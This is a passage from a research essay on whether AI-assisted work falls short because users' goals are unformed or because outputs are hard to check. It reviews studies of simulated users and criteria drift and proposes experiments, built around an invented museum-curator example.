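Kim and colleagues come closest to the curator's problem, because their simulated user starts without access to most of her own preferences. They use this simulated user to train models that help people work out what they want.

They begin with a finished piece of work, such as a story from Reddit, a news article or a drawing. A language model lists specific requirements that the work satisfies, restates them in increasingly general terms, and arranges them in trees from general to specific. One branch might run from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" to "includes a cat". A typical piece yields about 27 of these requirements, called intents, spread over five or six trees. The simulated user starts the conversation aware of only some of the most general ones.

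Let *I*ₜ be the set of intents she has discovered by turn *t*, and let *R*(*I*ₜ) be the undiscovered intents directly below them in the trees. After the AI's response *r*ₜ, her intents become

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ {*i* ∈ *R*(*I*ₜ) : φ(*r*ₜ, *i*) = 1}

where φ(*r*ₜ, *i*) equals 1 if the response asks specifically about intent *i* or includes something that satisfies it, and 0 otherwise. If she already knows that she wants a pet in the story, she discovers that she wants a cat when the AI writes about a cat or asks whether the pet should be one.

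Near misses can also help reveal an intent. If the intent is "cat", a story about a dog adds 0.25 to its running score. Once the score passes a randomly chosen threshold, the intent moves from undiscovered to emerging, or from emerging to discovered. While an intent is emerging, the simulated user can only hint at it, perhaps by suggesting a smaller animal.

She can state an intent only after she has discovered it, so open questions fail. If the AI asks what type of pet she wants, she cannot say "a cat", because "cat" is not yet in *I*ₜ. The question does not mention cats either, so φ stays at 0 and she discovers nothing. Her answer is vague and gives the AI no new information.

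Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on conversations with such users. Their main measure is the percentage of intents the user discovers within five turns, excluding those that every model or no model uncovered. They compared the trained models with the originals, and with the originals instructed to help users discover their intent.

| Percentage of intents discovered | Untrained | With instructions | Best trained version |
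|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, creative writing | 38.2 | 37.7 | 42.4 |
| Llama, technical writing | 49.1 | 43.6 | 49.0 |
| Llama, drawing | 45.6 | 40.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, creative writing | 35.2 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen, technical writing | 40.7 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen, drawing | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.9 |

Training helped in five of the six comparisons. Instructions alone made Llama worse because it responded mainly by asking clarifying questions that the simulated users could not answer, while Qwen offered concrete options. The simulated users could not answer because the researchers had given them a rule against it, so this result doesn't show that questions fail to help people with unformed intent. If someone asked the real curator how her exhibition should end, she might say that she had never considered it and then start thinking about it.

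Kim and colleagues are candid about their other assumptions. The simulated user never abandons an intent once she has discovered it. They also say that they model discovery rather than construction, meaning that the user already has a disposition toward what she ends up wanting and only has to recognise it. They acknowledge that real people may start with no direction at all and construct their intent in the conversation, which would give the AI more influence over the result. (Whether real people discover their preferences or construct them is a question for studies of people.)

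In the simulation, the AI can speed up or delay the user's discoveries but cannot change what there is to discover. A story about a dog can bring her closer to realising that she wants a cat, but however good it is, it cannot make her want a dog. If researchers built such a tree from the exhibition the curator eventually wanted, a mock-up of the shipyard closing could only help her see that she preferred the port as it is today. But the real curator might have found the mock-up moving and kept it.

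The simulation also assumes, less obviously, that the user always knows which of her requirements the AI has satisfied so far. A fixed-answer study holds *f*, the share of decisions with a settled standard, at 1 and measures only *v*, the success rate on those decisions. This simulation instead lets *f* grow during the conversation while the user has almost no difficulty in checking. It can therefore show whether one model is better than another at helping her form intents, but not whether she would have gained more from help with checking.

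Kim and colleagues also ran a study with 75 people recruited online to write a story, a poem or a personal essay. Each person worked for at least eight turns with the untrained Qwen model, the same model with instructions, or the trained version. 84% of those who used the trained version rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the model with instructions. If the three groups were equal in size, these figures are 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the trained and untrained versions differed by only one person. Users of the trained version were also more satisfied early in the conversation, and their writing times varied less.

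The researchers assumed that participants would begin without fully formed intents. This is plausible for someone who has just picked a topic from a list, but the researchers did not record what participants wanted beforehand, so they cannot tell how much it changed or when. The participants' comments are mixed. One person said that options from the model with instructions "triggered thoughts and ideas of my own", which sounds like intent formation. Someone who used the trained version said that it "anticipated what I was thinking", which sounds more like an intent she already had.

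To check whether people keep the intents they discover, the researchers looked for reversals in all 75 conversations and found them in only four. In one, a person asked for free verse and later wanted the poem to rhyme. This is some support for their assumption, but the true figure could be higher. The researchers checked by hand only the conversations that a language model had picked out as seeming to contain a reversal, so they would not have seen any that the model missed. They also did not count cases in which a user tried one of the AI's suggested directions and then asked for another, because they regarded this as browsing. That is reasonable, but trying something and dropping it is also a way of changing one's mind. The sessions may also have been too short for some reversals to appear, since participants spent about 15 minutes on the task on average, while the curator needed a month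 and a room full of visitors.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

Simulated users are useful for testing how an AI behaves when a user's intent is unformed. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a simulated user asks for a story about a corporate fugitive who is actually the CEO, and feels vaguely unhappy with the setting and the technology in the first draft. The untrained Qwen model keeps making small changes to the same story. The trained model offers three different versions, and the user realises that she wants a cyberpunk setting and stolen technology. The untrained model typically worked on one version at a time. In creative writing, it offered only single drafts, with no alternatives, in 91% of its runs of three consecutive turns. A curator with an unformed intent would have good reason to avoid such a model.

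Simulation also allows comparisons that would be impossible with people. Researchers can send the same undecided user to several models, with no memory of the other conversations. A real curator who made up her mind about the last room while working with one model could not start undecided with the next. Simulation is also cheap, at about 19 cents for a five-turn conversation, including building the trees.

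Kim and colleagues checked whether their result depended on one simulated user. When they changed the language model that played the user, or altered some of the user's rules, their trained Llama model still uncovered between 6.0% and 9.3% more than the best alternative, in relative terms. But all these versions kept the fixed trees, so they do not test the assumption that matters most here.

Another check used a simulator from an earlier project, CollabLLM. Its simulated user has a finished article in mind from the start but has not described it, so her problem is articulation. The trained model also did better here, scoring 0.274 for how closely its text matched the article, against 0.239 for the untrained model. The same model therefore helped both users whose intent was formed and users whose intent was not. If real curators planned better exhibitions with its help, researchers could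 not infer that the curators' intent had been unformed.

Simulated users also cannot show how often real people's intent is unformed. Zhou and colleagues' simulated user starts with every requirement, and Kim and colleagues' starts with a handful selected by a language model. A researcher could calculate the percentage of undecided points in either simulation, but even with many more conversations, it would only reflect the simulation's instructions.

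Letting a language model behave as a person would, without giving it a list of requirements, may not avoid this problem. Zhou and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 partly because GPT-5 and Claude failed to answer "don't know" or "don't care" as a non-expert would, even when instructed to. Researchers who used a model that always gives an answer would find that almost everyone's intent is fully formed.

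### Checking whether an analysis finds a known bottleneck

Simulated users have one direct use in separating the two limits, which is to test a planned analysis before researchers recruit anyone. Researchers would build one of the limits into a simulated population, generate the data that the planned study would collect, and check whether the analysis identifies that limit. This is a proposal, and none of the four studies did it.

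Suppose researchers simulate the curators at two museums, with invented numbers in the earlier formula, *P* = *f*·*v* + (1 − *f*)·*g*.

| | Museum A | Museum B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with a settled standard (*f*) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Success rate on those (*v*) | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Success rate on the rest (*g*) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Decisions that end well (*P*) | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| *P* if curators could check everything (*v* = 1) | 0.92 | 0.60 |
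| *P* if curators had every standard (*f* = 1) | 0.60 | 0.92 |

Museum A is designed so that evaluation difficulty is the bottleneck, and Museum B so that unformed intent is. But 56% of decisions end well in both, so the researchers would learn in an afternoon at their desks that they can't tell the museums apart from the quality of the finished exhibitions alone.

The check can also catch subtler mistakes. Suppose the researchers plan to give some curators a verification aid and others an elicitation aid, and to infer the bottleneck from whichever aid helps more. In Museum A, the verification aid is weak and raises *v* only from 0.60 to 0.70. The elicitation aid, a set of mock-ups, raises *f* from 0.90 to 0.95, but seeing the mock-ups side by side also makes errors easier to notice, so *v* rises to 0.80. As a result, 65% of decisions end well with the verification aid and 77% with the elicitation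 aid. The researchers would conclude that unformed intent is the bottleneck. They can tell that this is wrong because they set up Museum A themselves, but with real curators they would have no way of noticing the mistake.

An analysis that always identified unformed intent as the limit would be right about Museum B, so the researchers need to test theirs on both museums. They should also include a museum where most failures are joint, since removing either limit alone would help little there. They should repeat each simulated study many times with the number of participants they can afford. If the analysis identifies the right limit in only 600 of 1,000 simulated studies with 30 curators each, they need more curators or a better measure.

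None of the existing simulators would work for this without changes. Kim and colleagues' simulated user can form intents, but it would also have to overlook some of the AI's errors. Zhou and colleagues' would need to be able to say that it has not decided. Allaham and colleagues suggest hiding parts of the reference solution from their simulated developer, or making its answers uncertain or inconsistent, to test how well their method works with an imperfect informant. They have not run this test, and they propose it for a different purpose, but hiding parts of the solution would create a known number of points on which the developer has no answer. For any elicitation aid to help, the developer would also need a rule for arriving at an answer later, such as the one Kim and colleagues use.

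An analysis is worth trying on people only if it passes this check, and even then it may fail with them, because the simulation and the analysis can share a false assumption. For example, if the simulated curators never change their minds, an analysis that relies on stable preferences will look better than it is. The researchers can add simulated curators who abandon their intents, or who adopt whichever ending has the most impressive mock-up, and measure how many it takes to make the analysis go wrong. They will still have to study real curators to learn how many behave this way.

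## How can goals be compared before and after people see AI outputs?

To learn how much of a real person's standard forms while she looks at AI outputs, researchers can record what she requires before she sees any and compare it with what she requires afterwards. Several studies have made parts of this comparison. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine industry practitioners to write automatic checks for a language model's work. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence, without treating hashtags as entities. Participants graded its answers as good or bad, while a tool called EvalGen suggested criteria and turned them into checks.

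Grading the answers changed the criteria participants were using to grade them, which Shankar and colleagues named *criteria drift*. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad answer. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model did. Two of them, for example, first required every entity to be a proper noun and later decided it was enough if most were. Another participant noticed that some answers listed "Nike" where the tweet said "#Nike", and said of deciding whether that was acceptable, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

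Unformed intent is only one possible explanation for the study's results. The researchers supplied the task, so participants may have lacked a standard because they had no stake in the tweets. Seven of the nine asked EvalGen for suggested criteria before they graded anything, so the study doesn't show what most of them would have required unaided. There was also no comparison group that spent the same time thinking about criteria without seeing answers. Evaluation was difficult too, since several participants said they could not judge some criteria, such as word count, as well as a program could.

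Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants adapted them to the answers they saw. They compare this to the way new cases keep the law from settling. Their study did not measure the effect of more time, as participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool.

### Drift, noise or a reaction to particular outputs

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recorded people's criteria before and after they saw outputs. The 20 participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had received help from such professionals. Each participant read three requests to a language model, such as one for advice on eating with Crohn's disease. For each request, they spent about 10 minutes writing criteria for a good answer, then about 15 minutes reading answers from three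 models and refining or adding criteria.

Some of the new criteria were responses to mistakes in the answers. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. The answer probably only prompted her to state a view she already held. Other new criteria were based on features of the answers, such as visual formatting. Neither the dietitians nor the teachers wrote any criteria about formatting before reading the answers, but afterwards the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 each and the teachers 1.8. The different groups' criteria also became more alike.

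Szymanski and colleagues ask whether they had observed genuine drift or a reaction to those particular answers, which they compare to overfitting in machine learning. Their experiment cannot distinguish the two, because everyone who read a given request saw the same three answers. No group revised its criteria without seeing answers, and the instructions invited people to refine or add criteria. Five language models that went through the same two stages also wrote criteria matching features of the answers, so criteria can come to match an output without anyone discovering what they want.

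No later study repeats Shankar and colleagues' experiment with a larger sample, but the largest related study shows how much of the apparent change could be noise. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated seven research ideas from their own fields in each of two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. An AI system produced six of the ideas, and the seventh came from a published paper. Participants did not know in advance that the seventh idea would reappear unchanged in the second round.

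The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. Individual ratings were much less steady. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points to be confidently called a real change. The importance participants attached to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly between rounds. Zhang and colleagues interpret the unsteady ratings as drift in human standards, but people who rated carelessly against a fixed standard would produce much the same pattern. The study also cannot isolate the effect of seeing AI outputs, because every participant rated AI ideas in both rounds.

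### Recording a sealed standard

A study that separates unformed intent from evaluation difficulty needs a better record of what people wanted at the start. Szymanski and colleagues have run the before-and-after comparison in the design proposed here, and Zhang and colleagues have run the delayed repeat, but neither study included the controls needed to separate the two explanations.

First, the curator records what she requires of the exhibition, before she has any contact with the AI or sees any criteria it suggests. She starts with a blank page and then receives a list of the 20 decisions. For each decision, she states a requirement, says that any reasonable choice will do, or says that she has not decided.

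The blank page shows what she would have told an agent unprompted. The list helps her state standards that she holds but would not think to mention. In answer to its question about the wall texts, she writes that a twelve-year-old must be able to read them. With only the blank page, she might not have stated this requirement until she had read the agent's texts, and the researchers would have wrongly concluded that she had not formed it beforehand.

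She also divides 100 points among her requirements to show how much each one matters. People may not know their own priorities. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people to choose, 15 times each, which of two emails they would rather have AI help them draft. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but the effort of writing the email predicted their choices and urgency did not. Weights based on what people said predicted 57.7% of choices, modestly fewer than the 61.3% predicted by weights based on what they chose.

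The curator should therefore also choose between pairs of short exhibition descriptions, so that researchers can estimate her weights from her choices. The descriptions should differ only in decisions for which she has already stated a requirement, because the next step is meant to introduce options she has never considered.

The researchers then seal the record. The agent never sees it and works from an ordinary brief, and the curator does not see it again until the study ends. In Shankar and colleagues' study, one participant twice marked an answer as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A curator who could see her old answers might do the same, which would make her standard look more stable than it is.

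In the second step, she reads three plans from the agent and approves or rejects each. In the third, she fills in the blank page and the list again. The fourth step repeats the third after perhaps three weeks, during which she sees no new plans.

The questionnaire may itself start a curator thinking about the last room. To test this, the researchers could have another group fill it in for the first time after reading the plans. If that group's answers match the second answers of the curators who filled it in twice, filling it in the first time probably had little effect.

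### Classifying the changes

The researchers compare the records decision by decision and sort the differences into five classes. Each class has at least one explanation other than a newly formed intent.

| Change | Example | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added | The last room goes from "not decided" to "the port as it is today" | She already held this view but had not stated it |
| Reinterpreted | "Readable by a twelve-year-old" comes to include texts that need a parent's help | She has lowered the requirement to what the agent can do |
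| Reweighted | The cost of the loans falls from 20 points to 5 | She was careless with the points |
| Dropped | She no longer requires a source for every date in the wall texts | She found the sources too hard to check |
| Reversed | She wanted a single route through the rooms and now wants visitors to wander | Her first answer was a slip |

This kind of coding has a precedent. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 practitioners at IBM as they refined criteria for an AI judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs. When participants scored outputs one at a time, the most common refinement, at 37%, was to make a definition more specific. One person who had asked for an "inclusive" email about an office party added that it should use words such as "holiday" and "festive".

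However, people can reword a criterion without changing their standard. Another participant told the judge to review each summary on its own and ignore the others. That instruction was meant to correct how the judge worked, and the participant's idea of a good summary may have stayed the same. Coders can look for an output that would pass one version of the criterion and fail the other. If they can't find one, they should record the change as a rewording. Shankar and colleagues' proper-noun example counts as a change in the standard, because an answer with two proper nouns and one common noun fails the original criterion and meets the revised one.

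### What the controls can rule out

One group of curators thinks about the exhibition for as long as the others spend reading, then fills in the form again without seeing any plans. Any changes they make come from unreliable answers or from having had time to think. To separate these two causes, the researchers could have half the group do an unrelated task instead of thinking about the exhibition.

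An experiment on a different kind of preference shows why a comparison group is useful. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) measured whether people preferred to discuss personal matters with an AI or a human, before and after 28 days of conversations with AI. The share preferring AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned to personal conversations and by 9.5 points among those who could talk about anything. It fell by 1.2 points among those assigned to impersonal topics. Without the impersonal group, the researchers could not have ruled out that the increases came from using AI for a month for any purpose, or from answering the question twice.

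A second control addresses evaluation difficulty, which can also change a standard. A curator who cannot trace sixty ownership histories in an afternoon might decide that an invoice for each object is enough, because she can check for one. Researchers can measure how often this happens by having another group of curators read plans that are trivial to check. The best way to prepare these plans is to print a specialist's finding beside every factual claim in the original three. If a curator's standard still changes, evaluation difficulty cannot be the reason.

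The researchers must confirm that these plans are easy to check. They could give several people the same written standard and see whether their verdicts agree. People who use their own standards may disagree even about plans that are easy to check, because their standards differ. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), expert evaluators agreed closely about verifiable faults such as illegible text, but once outputs were technically competent, their rankings increasingly reflected taste.

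The remaining control addresses Szymanski and colleagues' question about particular outputs. The researchers find curators who have similar sealed standards and are all undecided about the last room. They randomly assign half the curators to read plans that end with the closing of the shipyard, and the other half to read plans that end with the port as it is today. If both halves come to want much the same ending, they have probably *discovered* a preference that they were already disposed to have. If each half wants the ending it read about, its members may have *constructed* the preference from the plans, or the plans may merely have *anchored* them, pulling their answers toward the first option they saw.

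People may still be discovering their preferences even if their answers depend on which plans they read. If they resembled Kim and colleagues' simulated users, for instance, the two halves would answer differently because each had a chance to discover only some of its preferences. The researchers can test for this by having the two halves swap plans after the delayed record and then fill in the form again.

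Suppose that just after reading, 70% of the curators with shipyard plans want the shipyard ending, compared with 30% of those with port plans. If the gap has closed three weeks later, anchoring probably caused it. If the gap lasts three weeks but closes once everyone has read both sets of plans, each half had probably been missing an option it would have liked. If the gap remains even then, the first plans probably shaped what people want. These inferences are uncertain because some anchors may last longer than three weeks. Agreement between the two halves can also mislead. If every plan came from the same AI model and featured a touchscreen, both halves might come to want touchscreens.

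*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) provides some evidence that how people encounter outputs affects the standards they write. Its system proposes test cases likely to expose ambiguities in a user's instructions for a language model, asks the user to explain each failure, and generates similar cases. In a controlled study, 16 participants wrote more detailed instructions with this system than with a baseline system, including explicit boundaries and examples. The curator study should therefore use the same reading procedure for both sets of plans, so that only the content differs.

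### A worked example

In an invented example, each curator's record has 20 entries. Curators who fill in the form again without seeing plans change an average of three entries (15%). Those who read ordinary plans change seven (35%), and those who read the plans with specialists' findings change six (30%).

Unreliable answers and time to think account for the first 15 percentage points of the change. Seeing ordinary plans adds another 20 points, while seeing plans that are trivial to check adds 15 instead. On these figures, 15 of the 20 points added by seeing outputs would have occurred even if the curators could have checked everything effortlessly. The other five may come from evaluation difficulty.

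The five-point difference is less certain than the other two. If the share of changed entries varies between curators with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and each group has 60 curators, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 5.4 points. The study would then show convincingly that exposure matters, with or without easy checking, but it could not establish whether evaluation difficulty contributed five points or none. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 430 curators per group, so researchers may need to study a more common occupation.

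Besides making checking easier, the specialists' findings could draw a curator's attention to the ownership histories. She might then think harder about which objects she wants to borrow, or have less time to think about the last room. As a control, another group could read the plans with notes that are just as long but don't help with checking, such as each object's dimensions.

The percentages also count all changes equally, although the last room matters more than the font on the labels. Researchers should therefore also report the changes by class and by weight. If most of the changes among curators with the specialists' findings were additions to heavily weighted decisions they had marked "not decided", that would be much better evidence of unformed intent than the same number of small adjustments to points.

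Even a clear result would show only that the curators' standards were unsettled. It would not show that unformed intent is the bottleneck, because the agent might have guessed what the curators would later want. To find out whether the unsettled standards did any harm, the researchers need to examine the plans themselves.

### Scoring one plan against standards from different dates

The researchers can take a plan that the curator approved and have specialists score it against her initial, revised and delayed standards. The specialists apply the curator's requirements, not their own, and do not know which version of her standard came first. Where any reasonable choice will do, they count the decision as met unless the choice is unreasonable. One curator's results might look like this, again with invented numbers.

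| Version of her standard | Decisions that meet it | Decisions that violate it | Not decided | Score on settled decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10 | 2 | 8 | 83% |
| Revised, just after seeing the plans | 11 | 6 | 3 | 65% |
| Delayed, three weeks later | 12 | 5 | 3 | 71% |

The plan is the same in every row. Its two violations of the initial standard are failures of evaluation, because she already had those requirements when she approved the plan and missed both violations. One is the painting whose ownership history rests on the wrong invoice. Reading the three plans then led her to settle five of the eight undecided points, and the plan she had approved violated four of her new requirements.

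One of the four requirements did not last. Just after reading another plan that had a large screen in the entrance hall, she wanted one too, but three weeks later she wanted the hall left empty, as it is in the plan she approved. The other three requirements persisted, so by the delayed standard, the approved plan had three failures from unformed intent and two from evaluation difficulty. A fixed-answer study based on her initial standard would have found only the two from evaluation difficulty.

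Researchers have to follow individual decisions to reach this conclusion, because opposite changes can cancel out in the totals. For example, if the curator later lowers a requirement, a violation of the initial standard drops out of the count, but a new violation elsewhere can replace it.

The delayed standard seems the best guide to what she wants, because passing reactions have had time to fade. But it could mislead if every plan had wall texts written for adults, since she might have grown used to them and stopped asking for anything simpler. Her initial standard would then be a better guide to what the school classes need. Researchers should report all three scores and explain any large differences.

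Dated standards also help researchers tell whether an AI system has improved. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their system to match the first round of ratings and found that its ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round. However, ratings of the unchanged idea rose too. After they subtracted each person's change on that idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45. They conclude that the improvement disappeared, but the interval includes the original gain of 0.29, so the system may still have improved. The correction is imprecise partly because it relies on a single repeated idea per person. If researchers scored the old and new outputs against the same dated standard, they would avoid mistaking a change in someone's leniency for a change in the system.

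Researchers may want a language model to do the scoring, since everything must be scored three times. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether such a judge follows its criteria by reversing their meaning for 1,000 medical conversations while leaving the answers unchanged. A judge that followed the criteria should have reversed every verdict, but this one did so for only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% of answers from another. A language model had written the reversed criteria, and flaws in them may explain some of the failures. Still, a judge this insensitive could give the curator's plan nearly the same score against all three standards, and researchers could miss a change in her standard. Before relying on such a judge, they should reverse some of her requirements and check that its verdicts change.

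### Constructed preferences and choice blindness

The design assumes that the curator already has an intent for a sealed standard to record. In *The Construction of Preference*, Paul Slovic (1995) reviewed evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that the result depends on how they are asked. For example, many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but set a higher selling price on the second. If the curator's answers similarly depend on the form, differences between her records might reveal little about her intent.

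The controls partly answer this objection. Every group fills in the same form, which should influence them all about equally, so a difference between groups still shows an effect of the plans. The "not decided" option also lets the curator avoid inventing an answer on the spot. To test how far her answers depend on the form, the researchers could ask about some decisions twice, once as an open question and once as a choice between two options, and count a decision as settled only if the answers agree.

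The controls cannot remove the objection entirely. Suppose curators who read different plans form different standards, and the difference lasts and survives the swap. Then the standard a curator forms depends on which plans she reads first, and so does the number of decisions that "end well." The researchers could still report that she began without a standard, so her intent was unformed. But they could not say the plans revealed what she wanted all along, and anyone who chose the plans would have had some power over her exhibition.

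Choice blindness raises a different problem for comparing goals. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants missed most of the swaps. Many explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, and some cited features that only that face had.

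People's explanations of how their goals changed are therefore weak evidence. After reading the plans, the curator might sincerely say that she had always wanted to end with the port as it is today. But the sealed record, which does not rely on her memory, shows that she had marked the last room "not decided". For the same reason, the researchers should not ask her to sort her changes into discoveries and changes of mind.

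A harder case arises if she accepts an ending because the study has led her to believe that she chose it. The researchers could test how firmly she holds her answers by adapting Johansson and Hall's method, though this too is only a proposal. They would return her form with a few answers altered, ask her to explain them, and tell her about the alterations afterwards. Her answers are probably firmer than a quick judgment about a photograph, and she would almost certainly object to a form that said she would accept gaps in the ownership histories. But if she defended an ending she had never chosen for the last room, the researchers would have good reason to treat that decision as unsettled, even if she had written a requirement for it.

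## How can aids for checking and aids for forming goals be tested separately?

Comparing a curator's standards before and after she reads plans can show that her intent was unformed, but not that unformed intent was the bottleneck, because the comparison reduces neither that limit nor the difficulty of evaluating plans. Researchers therefore also need an experiment that reduces each limit and measures how much the exhibition improves. They could give some curators an aid for checking plans, some an aid for forming goals, some both and some neither. Researchers have tested many aids for checking and some aids for forming goals separately, but this two-by-two design is only a proposal.

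### Four groups of curators

The researchers recruit curators who are each about to plan an exhibition with the agent, and randomly assign them to the four groups. Before the agent starts work, the elicitation aid shows the curator two or three contrasting sketches for each of the 20 decisions, such as a last room about the shipyard and one about the port as it is today. The verification aid is an AI critic that points out where the finished plan breaks the curator's requirements and cites the document that proves it. Every curator then asks for changes, and the agent makes them. Specialists score the final plan against the curator's delayed standard, as in the before-and-after comparison.

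The earlier formula, *P* = *f*·*v* + (1 − *f*)·*g*, predicts how the groups will differ. Suppose that without aids, curators have a settled standard for half of their decisions (*f* = 0.5), and that 60% of those decisions end well (*v* = 0.6), compared with 30% of the rest (*g* = 0.3). Suppose also that the critic raises *v* to 0.9 and the sketches raise *f* to 0.8.

| Share of decisions that end well | No verification aid | Verification aid |
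|---|---|---|
| No elicitation aid | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Elicitation aid | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The critic adds 0.15 on its own and 0.24 for curators who have already used the sketches. The difference between these gains, 0.09, is called the interaction. It arises because the critic can only check the plan against requirements the curator has, and the sketches give her more of them. In the formula, it equals the rise in *f* multiplied by the rise in *v*, or 0.3 × 0.3. Separate experiments would find a gain of 0.15 from the critic and 0.09 from the sketches. A museum that added these gains would expect to reach 0.69 with both aids but would reach 0.78.

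Curators who use an aid also have more time to think about the exhibition, which might help them whatever the aid contains. Curators without an aid should therefore receive a placebo that takes just as long. The placebo for the sketches could be questions about facts the curators already know, such as the dimensions of the rooms. The placebo for the critic's report could be equally long notes on the size and weight of each object. A fifth group with no aids or placebos would show how much the extra time helps by itself.

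The researchers also need to measure directly whether each aid had its intended effect. For checking, they can plant errors in the plan that break requirements the curator has already stated, count how many she catches, and leave the planted errors out of the final score. *v* is higher than the share she catches, because the agent gets some decisions right without her. If the agent gets half of them right, *v* is 0.6 when she catches a fifth of its errors and 0.9 when she catches four fifths.

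To measure *f*, the researchers ask each curator which decisions she has settled, after she has used the sketches or their placebo but before she reads the plan. Because the question might prompt her to settle something, they can ask her about only ten of the twenty decisions, picked at random, and see whether those ten turn out better than the other ten.

These measures let researchers interpret a disappointing result. If the sketches did not improve the exhibitions, they may have settled no decisions, or only ones that the agent would have guessed correctly anyway. The benefit of a successful aid can also be lost at a later step, as may have happened in Allaham and colleagues' study.

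### Why the more helpful aid need not reveal the bottleneck

In the example, the verification aid helps more than the elicitation aid, which correctly identifies evaluation difficulty as the bottleneck. But this result depends on the strength of the two aids. If the museum had a weaker critic that raised *v* only to 0.7, the critic would add 0.05 and the sketches would still add 0.09. The researchers would then conclude that unformed intent was the bottleneck, although nothing about the curators had changed. Comparing aids of unequal strength can show which one the museum should buy, but not which limit holds its exhibitions back.

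The researchers cannot fix this by making the aids equally strong, because catching one more error in ten and settling one more decision in ten cannot be measured in a common unit. They can instead compare what a perfect aid of each kind would do. If curators could check everything, *v* would be 1 and *P* would rise from 0.45 to 0.65, a gain of 0.20. If they had a standard for everything, *f* would be 1 and *P* would rise to 0.60, a gain of 0.15. Evaluation difficulty is therefore the bottleneck, by a margin of 0.05.

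If curators already use an excellent critic, so that *v* is 0.95, perfect checking would gain only 0.025, while a complete set of standards would gain 0.325. With these values of *f* and *g*, complete standards help more than perfect checking once *v* passes 0.65, because perfect checking raises *P* to *f* + (1 − *f*)·*g*, or 0.65, and complete standards raise it to *v*. A museum that bought a critic on the researchers' advice might later need help forming standards instead.

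A better agent can have the opposite effect, making checking the greater limit. If the agent guessed what curators would later want well enough to raise *g* from 0.30 to 0.55, a complete set of standards would add only 0.025, while perfect checking would still add 0.20. A diagnosis therefore holds only for the agent, tools and kind of work tested.

Nobody can build a perfect aid of either kind, but researchers can come close to one for checking by adding specialists' findings to the plan, as in the before-and-after study. They can't do the same for forming standards, because no specialist can look up what the curator will want. Instead, they have to estimate *f*, *v* and *g* from the direct measures and calculate what a perfect aid would gain.

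The researchers can use the four groups to test the formula behind the calculation. If the group with both aids scored 0.70 instead of the predicted 0.78, one explanation would be that the critic works less well on new standards than on old ones. In that case, the success rate on new standards would be about 0.63 instead of 0.9, and the researchers would have to lower their estimate of what a perfect elicitation aid could achieve.

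### How many curators the experiment needs

Suppose that within each group, the share of decisions that end well has a standard deviation of 0.25 across curators. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size if it exists. At the usual 5% significance level, the example requires these numbers of curators in total across the four groups.

| Question | Predicted effect | Curators in total |
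|---|---|---|
| Does the verification aid help on average? | 0.195 | about 52 |
| Does the elicitation aid help on average? | 0.135 | about 108 |
| Does each aid help more alongside the other? | 0.09 | about 968 |
| Which of the two aids helps more? | 0.06 | about 1,090 |

The average effects take relatively few curators to detect because every curator contributes to both estimates. The critic's average effect, for example, is the difference between the half of the curators who have the critic and the half who don't, whether or not they also have the sketches. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so its margin of error is twice as large. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, and even more here because the interaction is smaller.

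The questions that require the most curators require fewer when the answer matters most. If the limits are nearly equal, as they are here, a museum loses little by tackling the wrong one first. If *v* were 0.95 and the researchers could supply perfect aids, the gains would differ by 0.30, and about 44 curators could show which was larger. The interaction can also be large. In the earlier example of mostly joint failures, it is six decisions out of 20, or 0.30, and detecting it would take about 88 curators.

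Researchers can also reduce the variation between people. In a *Confirmation bias* experiment described below, each participant answered 48 questions, and accuracy had a standard deviation across participants of only about 0.05, so 106 people were enough for 90% power to detect an improvement of about eight percentage points. A curator cannot plan 48 exhibitions, but if the number of decisions she had settled beforehand explained half of the variation in the results, researchers could adjust for it and recruit half as many curators.

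### How much have real verification aids helped?

The example assumes a critic that raises *v* by 30 percentage points, but the experiments closest to the verification half of the design have found much smaller effects. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured what each component of a verification aid contributes by removing components while keeping the rest, a method called *ablation*. Participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. The aid was an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, gave a verdict and stated its confidence.

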